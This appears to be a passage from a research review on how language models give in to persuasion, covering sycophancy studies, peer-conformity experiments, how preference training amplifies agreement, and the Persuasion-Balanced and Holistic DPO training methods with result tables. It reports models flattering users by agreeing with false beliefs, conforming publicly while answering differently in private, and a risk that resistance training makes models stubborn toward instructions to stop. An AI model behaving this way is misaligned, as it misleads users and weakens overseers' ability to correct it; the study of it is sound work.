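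Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, an all-wrong group raised the rate of harmful change by 47 points, while an all-correct group raised the rate of helpful change by only 19 points. But the mixed group already favored the truth, because three peers gave the right answer and the other three gave three different wrong ones. That left less room for an all-correct group to add anything. It is fairer to compare the rates for the two unanimous groups directly. These were 62.9% for harmful change and 51.5% for helpful change, a much smaller gap. The researchers also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped with them.

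Models also adopt a wrong answer more often when the peers giving it are labeled as members of their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven peers all agreed on, and varied only how the peers were labeled. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time with no labels, 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another group. These figures average over three kinds of group: AI systems and humans, model families, and the arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green".

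The meaningless colors produced the largest drop, to 4.2% when the majority had the other color. A human majority influenced the models about as much as an unlabeled one, perhaps because training rewards deferring to people, or because they treat unlabeled participants as human.

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people facing a unanimous wrong majority gave in on about 32% of trials, and a single ally who gave the right answer cut this to about 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found no such protection in models. An ally from the majority's group made no clear difference. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from the other group, the models followed the wrong majority more often than with no ally (21.4% against 16.7%).

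Under the switching rule, a label should count only if it helps predict whether the peers are right. "Group Green" doesn't, so the lower rate for that group isn't evidence of better judgment. The majorities in this study were always wrong, so discounting them for any reason looks like good judgment. If the models discount correct majorities from the other color in the same way, they will also miss corrections.

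Asking the models to reason step by step halved their rate of conformity to unlabeled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Labeling the peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, even though the peers were just as wrong as before.

### How training on human preferences increases yielding

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be behind the overreaction to criticism. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older method that uses a separate scoring model.)

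Training of this kind raises the scores of the model's replies while keeping the model close to its starting version. In the ideal case, it multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly the training favors higher scores, then rescales the probabilities so they total 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply and β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so the trained model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time.

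A small preference for agreement can therefore make agreement much more common. With β = 1, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would agree about 3% of the time, so the effect is weakest when the starting model assigns a high probability to its own answer. When scores vary within each group of replies and the optimization is weak, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can be enough to increase agreement.

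The scores are learned from people's comparisons of pairs of replies, and only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply can create a gap between the two groups. In the standard scoring method, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing reply, so the scores can favor correction even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose judges prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is outrageous. The agreeing replies win 54% of comparisons overall, but the scores favor correction because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

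The researchers tested how often real scores favor agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions from TriviaQA and similar sets. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating several ordinary replies and keeping the top-scoring one made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model fully trained with this method was also more sycophantic than its starting version.

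So preference training doesn't always push models towards agreement. On most of these questions, replies that corrected the user scored higher than replies that agreed. The damage comes from the remaining third or so, which a developer could in principle find in advance by scoring sample replies.

Judges may favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. The researchers guess that shared false beliefs are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the question also judges the replies, but they didn't test this. They propose penalizing agreement only when the user is wrong, which they also didn't test. That condition is essential for a model working in a team, because a penalty on all agreement would make it accept fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

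However, approval-seeking can't fully explain why models go along with a user's false belief. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models that only a private grader would see their answers, the models followed the user's belief about as often as before.

### Lucky guesses, forced choices and polite agreement

In Soffer and colleagues' study, unlabeled peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer persuaded models 13% of the time. In Qu and colleagues' study, peers who were also unanimous and wrong persuaded models 63% of the time. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts. Rates like these depend heavily on the test, and three problems in particular can distort them.

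The first is the lucky guess. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the other 40, getting 10 right. If the experimenter asks again and the model guesses afresh, on average 7.5 of the 10 lucky answers become wrong and 7.5 of the 30 wrong ones become right. The experimenter would record that the model gave up 11% of its right answers and corrected 25% of its wrong ones, even though persuasion played no part.

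One remedy is to screen the questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only those that a model still answers correctly after the options swap places. Another is to add a control. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same conversation with and without the line of disagreement and counts only the difference. The drawback of screening is that it can remove questions on which a model is close to undecided. Effects in the second study were several times larger on those questions, so a test without them would miss much of the yielding that happens in practice. Still, questions that the models answered with certainty made up about half of the total effect in the most affected models.

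Taking only a model's most likely reply removes the randomness but hides how often the model gives in. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that a model that gives in on 20% of attempts would then appear never to give in, so they drew 20 replies per question.

The second problem is forced choice. On a yes-or-no question, a model that becomes less sure of "yes" can only show it by answering "no", and all of Huang and colleagues' scores come from such questions. A preference for one of the two words can also look like persuasion. In one of Laban and colleagues' tasks, models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, and about 94% of GPT-4's changes were from "inconsistent" to "consistent".

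Small changes in the format of a challenge also affect how often models give in. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the challenge and into the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave in 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often. When the challenge named a specific alternative answer, the share of replies that followed the user rose by 14 to 50 points. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found almost no relation between how eleven frontier models ranked under a bare challenge and how they ranked under an opposing opinion. A model that stands up well to "Are you sure?" may therefore do badly against a teammate who proposes an answer.

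The third problem is that a model's reply to an argument may not match its answer. A model can write "You're right" and still give its old answer when asked separately, or reject an argument and then change its answer. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by asking the question again after each turn, in a separate exchange that they left out of the main conversation.

Two studies suggest that models sometimes go along with a group for reasons other than its evidence. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave eight models private opinions against a social norm and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. The models publicly conformed in 64% to 94% of cases. These were assigned opinions about norms, so the rates may not carry over to trivia. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 hardly reacted when its vote was public, but it sided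 with its peers much more often in a condition where it faced evaluation.

A team's score depends on the answers its models give in the discussion, so a model that gives up a right answer out of politeness lowers the score as much as one that was persuaded. The remedy may be different, though. If the model still gives the right answer in a separate exchange, its team could recover that answer by polling members privately after the discussion.

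## How does Persuasion-Balanced Training work, and what did it change?

Training a model to handle disagreement requires many conversations in which one side is right, each with good and bad replies. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues generated them by having two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, argue about trivia. The models have about 7 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used two different models so that the answers would differ more often. The questions came from TriviaQA, which includes the correct answers, so a program could mark every response.

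### Growing a tree of conversations

Each model first answers without seeing the other's answer. When the second model could see the first one's answer, it usually adopted that answer, even if it would have said something else on its own, so the models had nothing to discuss.

If the initial answers differ, the models alternate between two roles. The persuader writes three replies: one that argues logically, one that appeals to emotion and one that tries to establish its credibility. The persuadee writes two replies. For one, it is told to always disagree and never change its answer, even if that means introducing an incorrect one. For the other, it is told that its teammate is an expert who is always right and that it should agree when possible.

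The researchers use the two instructions to get both reactions to the same message, holding and switching, whatever the model would have done without them. They then check the answers to see which reaction was better. When they test a trained model, they give it a neutral prompt, so it has to decide for itself whether to hold or switch.

Since each reply can receive several replies of its own, a single question grows into a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the two models agree or after four turns, counting the initial answers. In the paper's example, the question is which singer recorded three James Bond themes. One model correctly says Shirley Bassey, and the other says Paul McCartney. The first model then either accepts McCartney, which ends that branch, or insists on Bassey, in which case the second model gives three different replies. The whole tree has seven turns,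 including the two initial answers.

### Scoring a turn by what follows it

Each turn in the tree gets a score. A turn earns one point if it gives the right answer, plus the scores of all the replies to it:

s(turn) = correct(turn) + the sum of s(reply) over all replies to that turn

Here correct(turn) is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The program starts at the ends of the branches, where there are no replies, and works back.

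Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" Model A first answers Canberra, which is right, and model B answers Sydney. A then writes its two replies as persuadee. In the resisting reply, it rejects Sydney but doesn't name another city.

| A's reply | Own point | Answers in B's replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I disagree. It isn't Sydney." | 0 | Canberra, Sydney, Canberra | 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
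| "You're right, it's Sydney." | 0 | None, because the models agree | 0 |

Neither reply contains the right answer, but the resisting one wins by 2 to 0 because it led B to say Canberra twice. If it had named Canberra itself, it would have scored 3. Turns without an answer also occur in the real data. In the Bentley conversation from the paper, one model opens by saying only that it is ready to answer the question.

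The program compares only replies to the same message, since those show how one conversation could have gone differently. The reply with the higher score becomes the preferred reply in a preference pair, and the other becomes the rejected one.

The scores can also favor the wrong reply. Suppose A had started with Sydney and B with Canberra. If A accepts the correction, its reply scores 1 and the branch ends. If A insists on Sydney, its reply adds no point, but B then answers three more times. If B says Canberra each time, A's mistake scores 3. Taken literally, the formula scores the mistake higher because it adds points instead of averaging them, and a longer branch has more points to add.

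This can't happen on the last turn, where nobody replies, and accepting the correction scores 1 while insisting scores 0. The decisive reply in the Bentley and Peters exchanges comes on that turn. But on the third turn, accepting a correct answer would often score lower than insisting on a wrong one. That may be one reason the trees yielded fewer examples of acceptance than of resistance.

### Filtering and balancing the pairs

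Before comparing scores, the researchers remove pairs that differ only in wording. "Shirley Bassey" and "Ms. Bassey" are the same answer, but a program that checks for exact matches might mark only one of them right. Training on that pair would teach a model to prefer one form of a name. To find these pairs, the researchers use Mistral-7B to extract the answer from each turn and Llama-3.1-8B to check whether the answers in a pair differ in meaning.

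The researchers then discard some of the resistance examples to balance them against the acceptance examples. Laban and colleagues had earlier suggested why the mix could matter. In ordinary training data, people may challenge a model mostly when it is wrong, so it could learn to give way whenever someone objects, without checking the objection. A mix made up mostly of resistance could teach the opposite habit. (Whether an even split is the best one is a separate question.)

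After these steps, the data contained 3,554 examples for training, 744 for choosing the best version of each model and 878 for the final test. The researchers used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They trained each model separately on balanced, resist-only and accept-only data. Acceptance examples were the scarcest, so the researchers limited the other two datasets to the size of the accept-only one.

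They also chose the best accept-only and resist-only versions using validation examples of the same kind as each version's training data, so a resist-only model that had stopped accepting any corrections would still have scored well in validation. The final tests of persuasion in both directions all use a balanced set.

### The two stages of training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on the better replies alone, for 240 steps. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this when the preference pairs come from a different model than the one being trained. Without it, Direct Preference Optimization would start from a model that assigns low probability to both replies in a pair. This is especially true of Llama-3.1-70B, which was trained on conversations between two models, each less than an eighth of its size.

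The second stage is Direct Preference Optimization itself. For each pair, training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] − β log[π(w)/π₀(w)])

Here b is the better reply and w is the worse one. Given the conversation so far, π(b) is the probability that the model in training gives to the better reply, and π₀(b) is the probability that a fixed copy of the model from before this stage gives to it. The ratio π(b)/π₀(b) shows how much more likely the reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the fixed copy.

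The loss comes from solving the earlier preference-training formula for a reply's score, r. Here the formula multiplies the reply's original probability, π₀, by e^(r/β) and then rescales to get the new probability, π, so a large β now means a small change. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every reply in the conversation. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the gap between two replies' scores can be calculated from the model's own probabilities. The standard Bradley-Terry model of judgment then takes σ of that gap as the chance that a judge prefers the better reply. The loss is small when this chance is close to 1.

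Suppose b keeps 1931 in the Bentley conversation, w gives in to 1998, and β is 0.5. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of keeping 1931 and halves the probability of giving in, the gap becomes 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.69. This raises σ to 0.67 and lowers the loss to 0.41.

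The pair's pull on the model is proportional to 1 − σ, so it also weakens, from 0.5 to 0.33. If the model had moved by the same amounts in the wrong direction, the pull would have grown to 0.67, which is why badly ranked pairs change the model most.

The loss depends on which reply scored higher in the tree, but not by how much, so a pair that scored 3 and 0 counts the same as one that scored 2 and 1. It also depends only on the gap between the two replies' likelihoods, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the worse one becomes less likely faster. The model then puts more probability on other replies.

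### Resistance to arguments for falsehoods

The first test used FARM (short for "Fact to Misinform"), a set of questions and persuasive falsehoods that Xu and colleagues built to study gullibility. The questions come from three existing collections: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Natural Questions (factual questions), and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception). The adversary made logical arguments for the false answer over several rounds.

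The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the falsehood, so lower is better. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Original | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 5.3 | 17.1 ± 5.8 | 41.8 ± 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4 ± 0.3 | 57.5 ± 13.0 | 29.9 ± 5.5 | 38.4 ± 3.5 |
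| Llama-3.1-70B | 60.8 ± 0.8 | 85.8 ± 2.1 | 15.1 ± 13.6 | 22.7 ± 4.0 |

Balanced training helped the largest model most, cutting the rate at which it gave way from 60.8% to 22.7%. The rate fell by 16 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by only about 2 points for Mistral-7B, which is less than the spread between Mistral-7B's runs. On average, resist-only training gave the lowest rate for every model, as one would expect on a test where giving way is always a mistake.

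Balanced training made the two smaller models adopt falsehoods more often on TruthfulQA, which the averages don't show. The rate rose from 31% to 55% for Mistral-7B and from 33% to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B, though with a spread of 13 points for the latter. Only the 70B model improved, from 38% to 28%.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B against adversaries who claimed expertise or appealed to emotion. The original model adopted about 48% of the falsehoods in each case, and the balanced version adopted about 32%. The gain therefore covered all three styles of persuasion included in the trees, not just logical arguments.

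### What happened after "Are you sure?"

The second test used 1,000 TriviaQA questions. After each answer, the simulated user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. This wording was among those that lowered accuracy the most in Laban and colleagues' experiments. The table gives accuracy before and after the challenge.

| Model | Original | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
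|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 → 31.9 | 53.7 → 34.7 | 38.6 → 37.8 | 50.0 → 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6 → 34.4 | 59.3 → 54.2 | 32.0 → 29.1 | 54.7 → 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.1 → 40.1 | 65.2 → 55.7 | 43.9 → 43.5 | 73.2 → 73.4 |

The original 70B model lost 33 points of accuracy when a user expressed doubt. The balanced version lost none. Its initial accuracy was as high as before training, with a spread of about 2.5 points both before and after the challenge, so training had changed how it reacted to doubt rather than how much trivia it knew. Accuracy could have held steady even if the model had changed some answers, as long as it switched as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The test therefore doesn't establish Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' claim that flip-flopping was completely eliminated.

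Balanced training made the small models steadier but lowered their initial accuracy, by about 7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 for Mistral-7B. Both still finished ahead of their original versions, by 18 and 15.5 points respectively.

Models given resist-only training lost at most 3 points of accuracy after a challenge, but they had much less accuracy to lose. In some runs they had stopped answering questions at all, which is why the resist-only 70B model's initial accuracy averaged 43.9% with a spread of 28 points. If a model has learned to reject whatever comes next in a conversation, refusing to answer may also satisfy the training, and the training loss does allow probability to move to replies outside the pairs. The researchers describe these runs as stuck in a local optimum, a state that small adjustments to the model can't improve, but they didn't trace how the runs got there.

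Accept-only training also reduced the damage from the challenge in all three models, which is odd for a method that teaches models to give way. For Llama-3.1-8B, the accept-only version's final accuracy was slightly higher than the balanced version's, at 54.2% against 52.4%, but the difference is well within the spread. One possible reason accept-only training helped is that "Are you sure?" contains no rival answer for the model to adopt. Since training on only one kind of example produced some of the improvement on this test, that part can't be due to the balance between the two kinds.

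Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and found that balanced examples can also fail. When the examples came from a single question-answering task, the average drop in accuracy after a challenge rose from 9.5 points to 17.3. Adding 40 different wordings of the challenge didn't help, but using three tasks cut the drop to 5.7 points. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which they had kept out of training, even their best versions lost 12 to 13 points, compared with 26.5 for the original model.

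So a lesson learned on one kind of question may not carry over to others. Persuasion-Balanced Training used only trivia, but the two Llama models improved on FARM, which suggests that the lesson did carry over to some extent. It may have helped that trivia covers many subjects, or that the preference pairs include bad replies as well as good ones, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these made the difference.

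### The test with both kinds of persuasion

Neither FARM nor "Are you sure?" rewards a model for accepting a teammate's correct answer, so the researchers built a test that does. It uses new conversations made the same way as the training data, half with misleading persuasion and half with corrective persuasion. The resistance column gives the percentage of misleading conversations in which the model ended with the right answer, and the acceptance column gives the same percentage for the corrective ones.

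| Model | Training | Resistance | Acceptance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 25.3 ± 0.0 | 65.6 ± 0.0 | 45.4 ± 0.0 |
| | Accept-only | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 62.6 ± 3.7 | 41.7 ± 1.4 |
| | Resist-only | 64.7 ± 10.2 | 22.4 ± 4.7 | 43.6 ± 7.4 |
| | Balanced | 53.0 ± 2.0 | 59.2 ± 6.3 | 56.1 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 27.1 ± 0.0 | 59.2 ± 0.0 | 43.2 ± 0.0 |
| | Accept-only | 27.6 ± 5.9 | 57.4 ± 10.3 | 42.5 ± 7.5 |
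| | Resist-only | 54.7 ± 7.0 | 19.4 ± 0.7 | 37.1 ± 3.7 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 ± 6.1 | 60.2 ± 0.5 | 61.0 ± 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 54.5 ± 1.5 | 61.5 ± 1.4 | 58.0 ± 0.2 |
| | Accept-only | 41.7 ± 10.1 | 66.2 ± 6.5 | 54.0 ± 8.0 |
| | Resist-only | 50.7 ± 16.5 | 13.7 ± 6.2 | 32.2 ± 11.3 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 ± 3.4 | 68.7 ± 3.5 | 74.6 ± 2.7 |

A model that never switched its answer, or one that always agreed, would score 50% overall on this test. The small models scored below that before balanced training. Training raised all three models above 50%, and their average overall score rose from 48.9% to 63.9%.

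Most of this gain came from resistance, which rose by 26 to 35 points. Acceptance rose by 7 points in the 70B model and by 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by 6 in Mistral-7B, a drop about as large as the spread between its runs. Balanced training therefore made models much firmer with little or no loss of acceptance, whereas resist-only training cut acceptance by 40 points or more in every model. The researchers write that only balanced training consistently improves both directions, but in Mistral-7B it improved resistance and may have reduced acceptance.

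Surprisingly, accept-only training raised the acceptance rate only in the 70B model, and by less than the spread. Balanced training raised it more. A model that had only learned to agree would have scored close to 100 on the acceptance half of the test, but the accept-only versions scored between 57 and 66. They must often have kept a wrong answer, given a third one or replied in a way that the marking program misread. The mislabeled Peters exchange makes misreading a real possibility.

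Resist-only training can fail even to improve resistance. The 70B model's resistance score fell from 54.5% to 50.7%, with a very large spread. The test counts refusing to answer as a wrong answer, so a run that stopped answering loses points in both halves of the test.

The replies are less impressive than the scores. In the Bentley exchange, the balanced model correctly keeps 1931, but its reply names first Vickers and then Rolls-Royce as the company that bought Bentley that year. In the Peters exchange, the resist-only model defends its mistake by describing an own goal by Helmut Haller, who actually scored for West Germany. Scores in the tree depend only on the answers, so training doesn't directly favor sound explanations over muddled ones.

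### Whose initial answer was it?

Unlike in an ordinary discussion, the earlier turns in the balanced test are fixed text from other conversations, and every model receives the same ones. Llama-3.1-70B may never have given the answer, 1931, that the text attributes to it. The test therefore measures whether a model keeps or abandons a position that the experimenters assigned to it.

A model can therefore score well without weighing the teammate's message. If it answered only from its own knowledge, it would be right in both halves whenever it knew the answer, and its overall score would be about the same as its accuracy when working alone. After balanced training, the three models answered 50%, 55% and 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before any challenge, and scored 56%, 61% and 75% overall on the balanced test.

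These numbers are close, but they come from different questions. Two small models had disagreed on the questions in the balanced test, so those questions were probably harder than average. If so, the trained models would have done worse answering them alone, and the discussion did help. Testing the same questions with and without discussion would show whether it did.

A model that simply went back to its own knowledge would still improve on the original models. It would reduce both errors that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3: overreacting to opposing advice and clinging to its own earlier answer. But it would gain nothing from a teammate who knew something it didn't.

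### What makes a trained model switch?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked for the features that determine whether the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B changes its answer. They took exchanges from the balanced test in which the model either adopted the teammate's answer or repeated its original one exactly. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features.

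They used six features. Two were the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the original answer and the teammate's answer. A third measured how much the model's answers varied when the researchers asked it the question 20 times before this training. Two more measured how confident each side sounded, and the last recorded whether the teammate was right. The formula predicted the model's choice correctly in 96.4% of cases. Only the weights on the two probabilities were statistically significant, and a formula using only those two features was right in 95.9% of cases.

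The researchers conclude that the model switches when it assigns a low probability to its current answer and a high probability to the teammate's. The reported weights don't quite fit this account. The formula is described as predicting whether the model will switch, and it gives the original answer's probability a weight of +0.36 and the alternative's a weight of −0.36. If that description is right, a model would be more likely to abandon its answer when it assigns that answer a higher probability.

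Most likely, the regression coded keeping the answer as 1 and switching as 0, which would make the signs match the researchers' account. The weight of −0.64 on how much the model's answers vary also fits this coding better, since a model that keeps giving different answers should be less likely to stick to one. That weight wasn't statistically significant, so it adds only a little support.

The two weights are equal and opposite, so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. This resembles the rule of switching to whichever answer is more likely to be right, except that the model seems to judge the likelihood entirely for itself once the teammate has proposed an answer. The teammate can still help correct mistakes, because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. A model that can't recall Martin Peters when asked about the 1966 final may find the name convincing once a teammate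 mentions it.

Choosing the more plausible answer can mislead a model, because false answers can be plausible too. On TruthfulQA, whose questions have tempting false answers, the two smaller models became easier to mislead after balanced training. A habit of choosing the more plausible answer would produce this result, and it would affect a larger model with better knowledge less. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

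How confident the teammate sounded made no clear difference. Ignoring confidence made sense in the training data, where a confident tone did not indicate who was correct. The researchers had told persuaders that their answer was right and ordered resisting models never to change theirs. But in a team whose members report their confidence honestly and accurately, a model that ignored it would lose the kind of information that helped pairs of people in Bahrami and colleagues' experiments.

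The regression can't show that training taught the model to follow its own probabilities, because the researchers ran it only on the balanced model. The original model may already have followed its own, in which case training may only have strengthened the habit. The researchers measured the probabilities by placing each answer after the words "Final answer:", but their description leaves open whether the model had already read the teammate's argument. If it had, a high probability for the teammate's answer could be the result of persuasion rather than its cause. The probabilities would then predict the final answer very well, but only because the two measure nearly the same thing.

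### What trivia and short answers leave out

The method works only when a program can check the answers, so it can't be used for disagreements about legal strategy or the design of an experiment. Someone would have to judge each turn in those disagreements, and could be swayed by the same arguments as the models.

All three models were also released by 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. The largest one benefited most, which is encouraging, but three models, two of them from the same family, are too few to establish a trend with size. A stronger model also starts with more right answers that it could be talked out of, so its results on an even mix of good and bad challenges are a weaker guide to how it would do in practice.

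In these tests, each trained model only received arguments, though Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested pairs of models that had to persuade each other. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model has changed its beliefs, if it has any, or is just going along with its teammate. Huang and colleagues guard against this by asking the question again separately, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues take the final answer from the conversation itself. That may be enough for measuring a team's score, but a model that had only learned to sound firm or agreeable could get the same results on their tests as one that had learned to compare answers.

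They also warn that training a model to resist persuasion could make it more stubborn and harder to control. The acceptance rates are somewhat reassuring about factual corrections, at least for the two Llama models, but not about instructions. A person who tells a model to stop a task isn't proposing an answer that the model can check against its own knowledge, and none of the training pairs covers that situation.

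## Does training in both directions hold up in other experiments?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues drew their training data and their balanced test from the same trivia collection and generated both in the same way, so their results don't show whether two-sided training works on other questions or with other kinds of message. In one later study, two-sided training helped a great deal on safety questions and a little on exam-style knowledge questions. In another, which compared bare disagreement with real evidence, models often got better at handling one and worse at handling the other, even after training on both. All three studies included Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it easier to see where their results really conflict.

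### Three rounds of persuasion and a hidden check

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DuET-PD, a test built from 2,246 multiple-choice questions. 1,300 come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard questions, and cover 13 subjects such as law, physics and psychology. The other 946 come from SALAD-Bench, where the right answer is the safe one. In one, a debt collector wants help finding a man's phone number, and the right option is to leave people alone unless they have given permission.

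The model first answers on its own. If it is right, it then receives three misleading messages in a row, all for the same wrong answer. If it is wrong, it receives three corrective ones. Each message names an answer as correct and is written in one of seven styles. Six of the styles support the answer by offering evidence, arguing logically, citing an expert, citing an institution, appealing to positive emotions, or appealing to negative emotions. The seventh gives no reason.

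GPT-4o-mini picked the most tempting wrong option for each question and wrote most of the appeals. It gave the right and wrong answers the same kind of support, so the form of a message doesn't help the model reading it decide between them. On one psychology question, for example, a "Dr. Jane Smith" backs the right answer and a "Dr. John Smith" backs the wrong one.

After each message, the model writes a reply. The researchers then run a hidden check like the one Huang and colleagues used, asking the original question again and leaving this exchange out of the conversation. The reply and the check don't always match. When asked whose experiences were least like those of the medieval traveler Ibn Battuta, Llama-3.1-8B first chose the Chinese admiral Zheng He. After a message arguing for Lorenzo de Medici, the right answer, it replied that this was correct but chose the Chinese monk Xuanzang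 in the hidden check. It settled on Lorenzo only after the second message.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models before trying any training. The table gives resistance and acceptance rates after three messages, averaged over the seven styles.

| Model | Knowledge: resistance | Knowledge: acceptance | Safety: resistance | Safety: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 26.3 |
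| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.2 | 95.2 | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 98.7 | 5.8 | 71.7 |
| Average of all nine | 20.7 | 93.2 | 47.9 | 54.2 |

Misleading messages cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions from 55.9% to 27.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37.4% to 1.3%. These are percentages of all the questions, including those the model got wrong at the start. The paper's discussion describes 27.3% as the share of its initially right answers that GPT-4o kept, but by the paper's formula that share is 48.9%.

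Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99% of corrections on knowledge questions, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, but it also adopted a wrong answer on 97% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Its higher acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that it is more open to good reasons, though Tan and colleagues interpret the difference as a trade-off between capability and adaptability.

Compared with a bare assertion, appeals to evidence raised the rate at which the two OpenAI models accepted corrections by 7.7 points and the rate at which they gave up right answers by 8.7 points, so the models got no better at telling true answers from false ones. The seven open models changed their answers about as often after a bare assertion as after any argument, and emotional appeals worked least well on them.

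Newer open models also gave up more right answers on safety than their predecessors. The rate rose from 44% to 75% between two versions of Qwen, from 46% to 67% for Mistral and from 81% to 94% for Llama. In *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), an article from A*STAR, the Singaporean research agency where part of the team works, team member Nancy Chen blames training for helpfulness. She may be right, but the newer Qwen and Mistral models also accepted far more corrections on the same questions (66% against 33% for Qwen, and 48% against 28% for Mistral), so they had become easier to persuade of both right and wrong answers. The newer Llama model accepted fewer corrections than its predecessor.

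### What Holistic DPO changed

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on half of the questions, using Direct Preference Optimization, and tested it on the other half. Their two-sided method, Holistic DPO, uses three types of preference pair:

- **Baseline** pairs contain only the question and favor the right letter over a wrong one.
- **Resist** pairs follow a misleading message. GPT-4o-mini, which has been given the right answer, writes a polite refutation, and the pair favors this over Llama's own reply. A second pair then favors the right letter in the answer check.
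- **Relent** pairs follow a corrective message. Here GPT-4o-mini thanks the teammate and explains why the new answer is better, and a second pair again favors the right letter.

Each question yields one Baseline pair and 42 others, two for each of three messages in seven styles. The full set has 1,124 Baseline, 24,486 Resist and 22,722 Relent pairs.

These counts imply that each question appears with only one kind of message, which is misleading if the untrained Llama had answered the question correctly and corrective if it hadn't. A model could fit such data without weighing the arguments, by keeping its answer when it already knew the right one and changing it otherwise.

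The researchers compared Holistic DPO with resist-only training, which leaves out the Relent pairs, and with a short instruction to think critically, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: initial accuracy | Resistance | Acceptance | Safety: initial accuracy | Resistance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.4 | 3.4 | 98.7 | 72.0 | 5.8 | 71.7 |
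| Instruction | 37.4 | 5.2 | 98.6 | 72.0 | 19.0 | 87.3 |
| Resist-only | 36.5 | 93.4 | 14.4 | 90.0 | 99.3 | 1.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 37.5 | 26.5 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 70.3 |

On the safety questions, Holistic DPO raised resistance by 80 points and lowered acceptance by only about one point. The trained model made fewer initial mistakes, so its acceptance rate is based on about 52 questions instead of 132, and these were probably harder. On the knowledge questions, acceptance fell by 9 points, and the model still gave up almost three quarters of its right answers. A*STAR reports that accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, but doesn't mention that this applies only to the safety questions. On the knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 1.3% to 9.9%.

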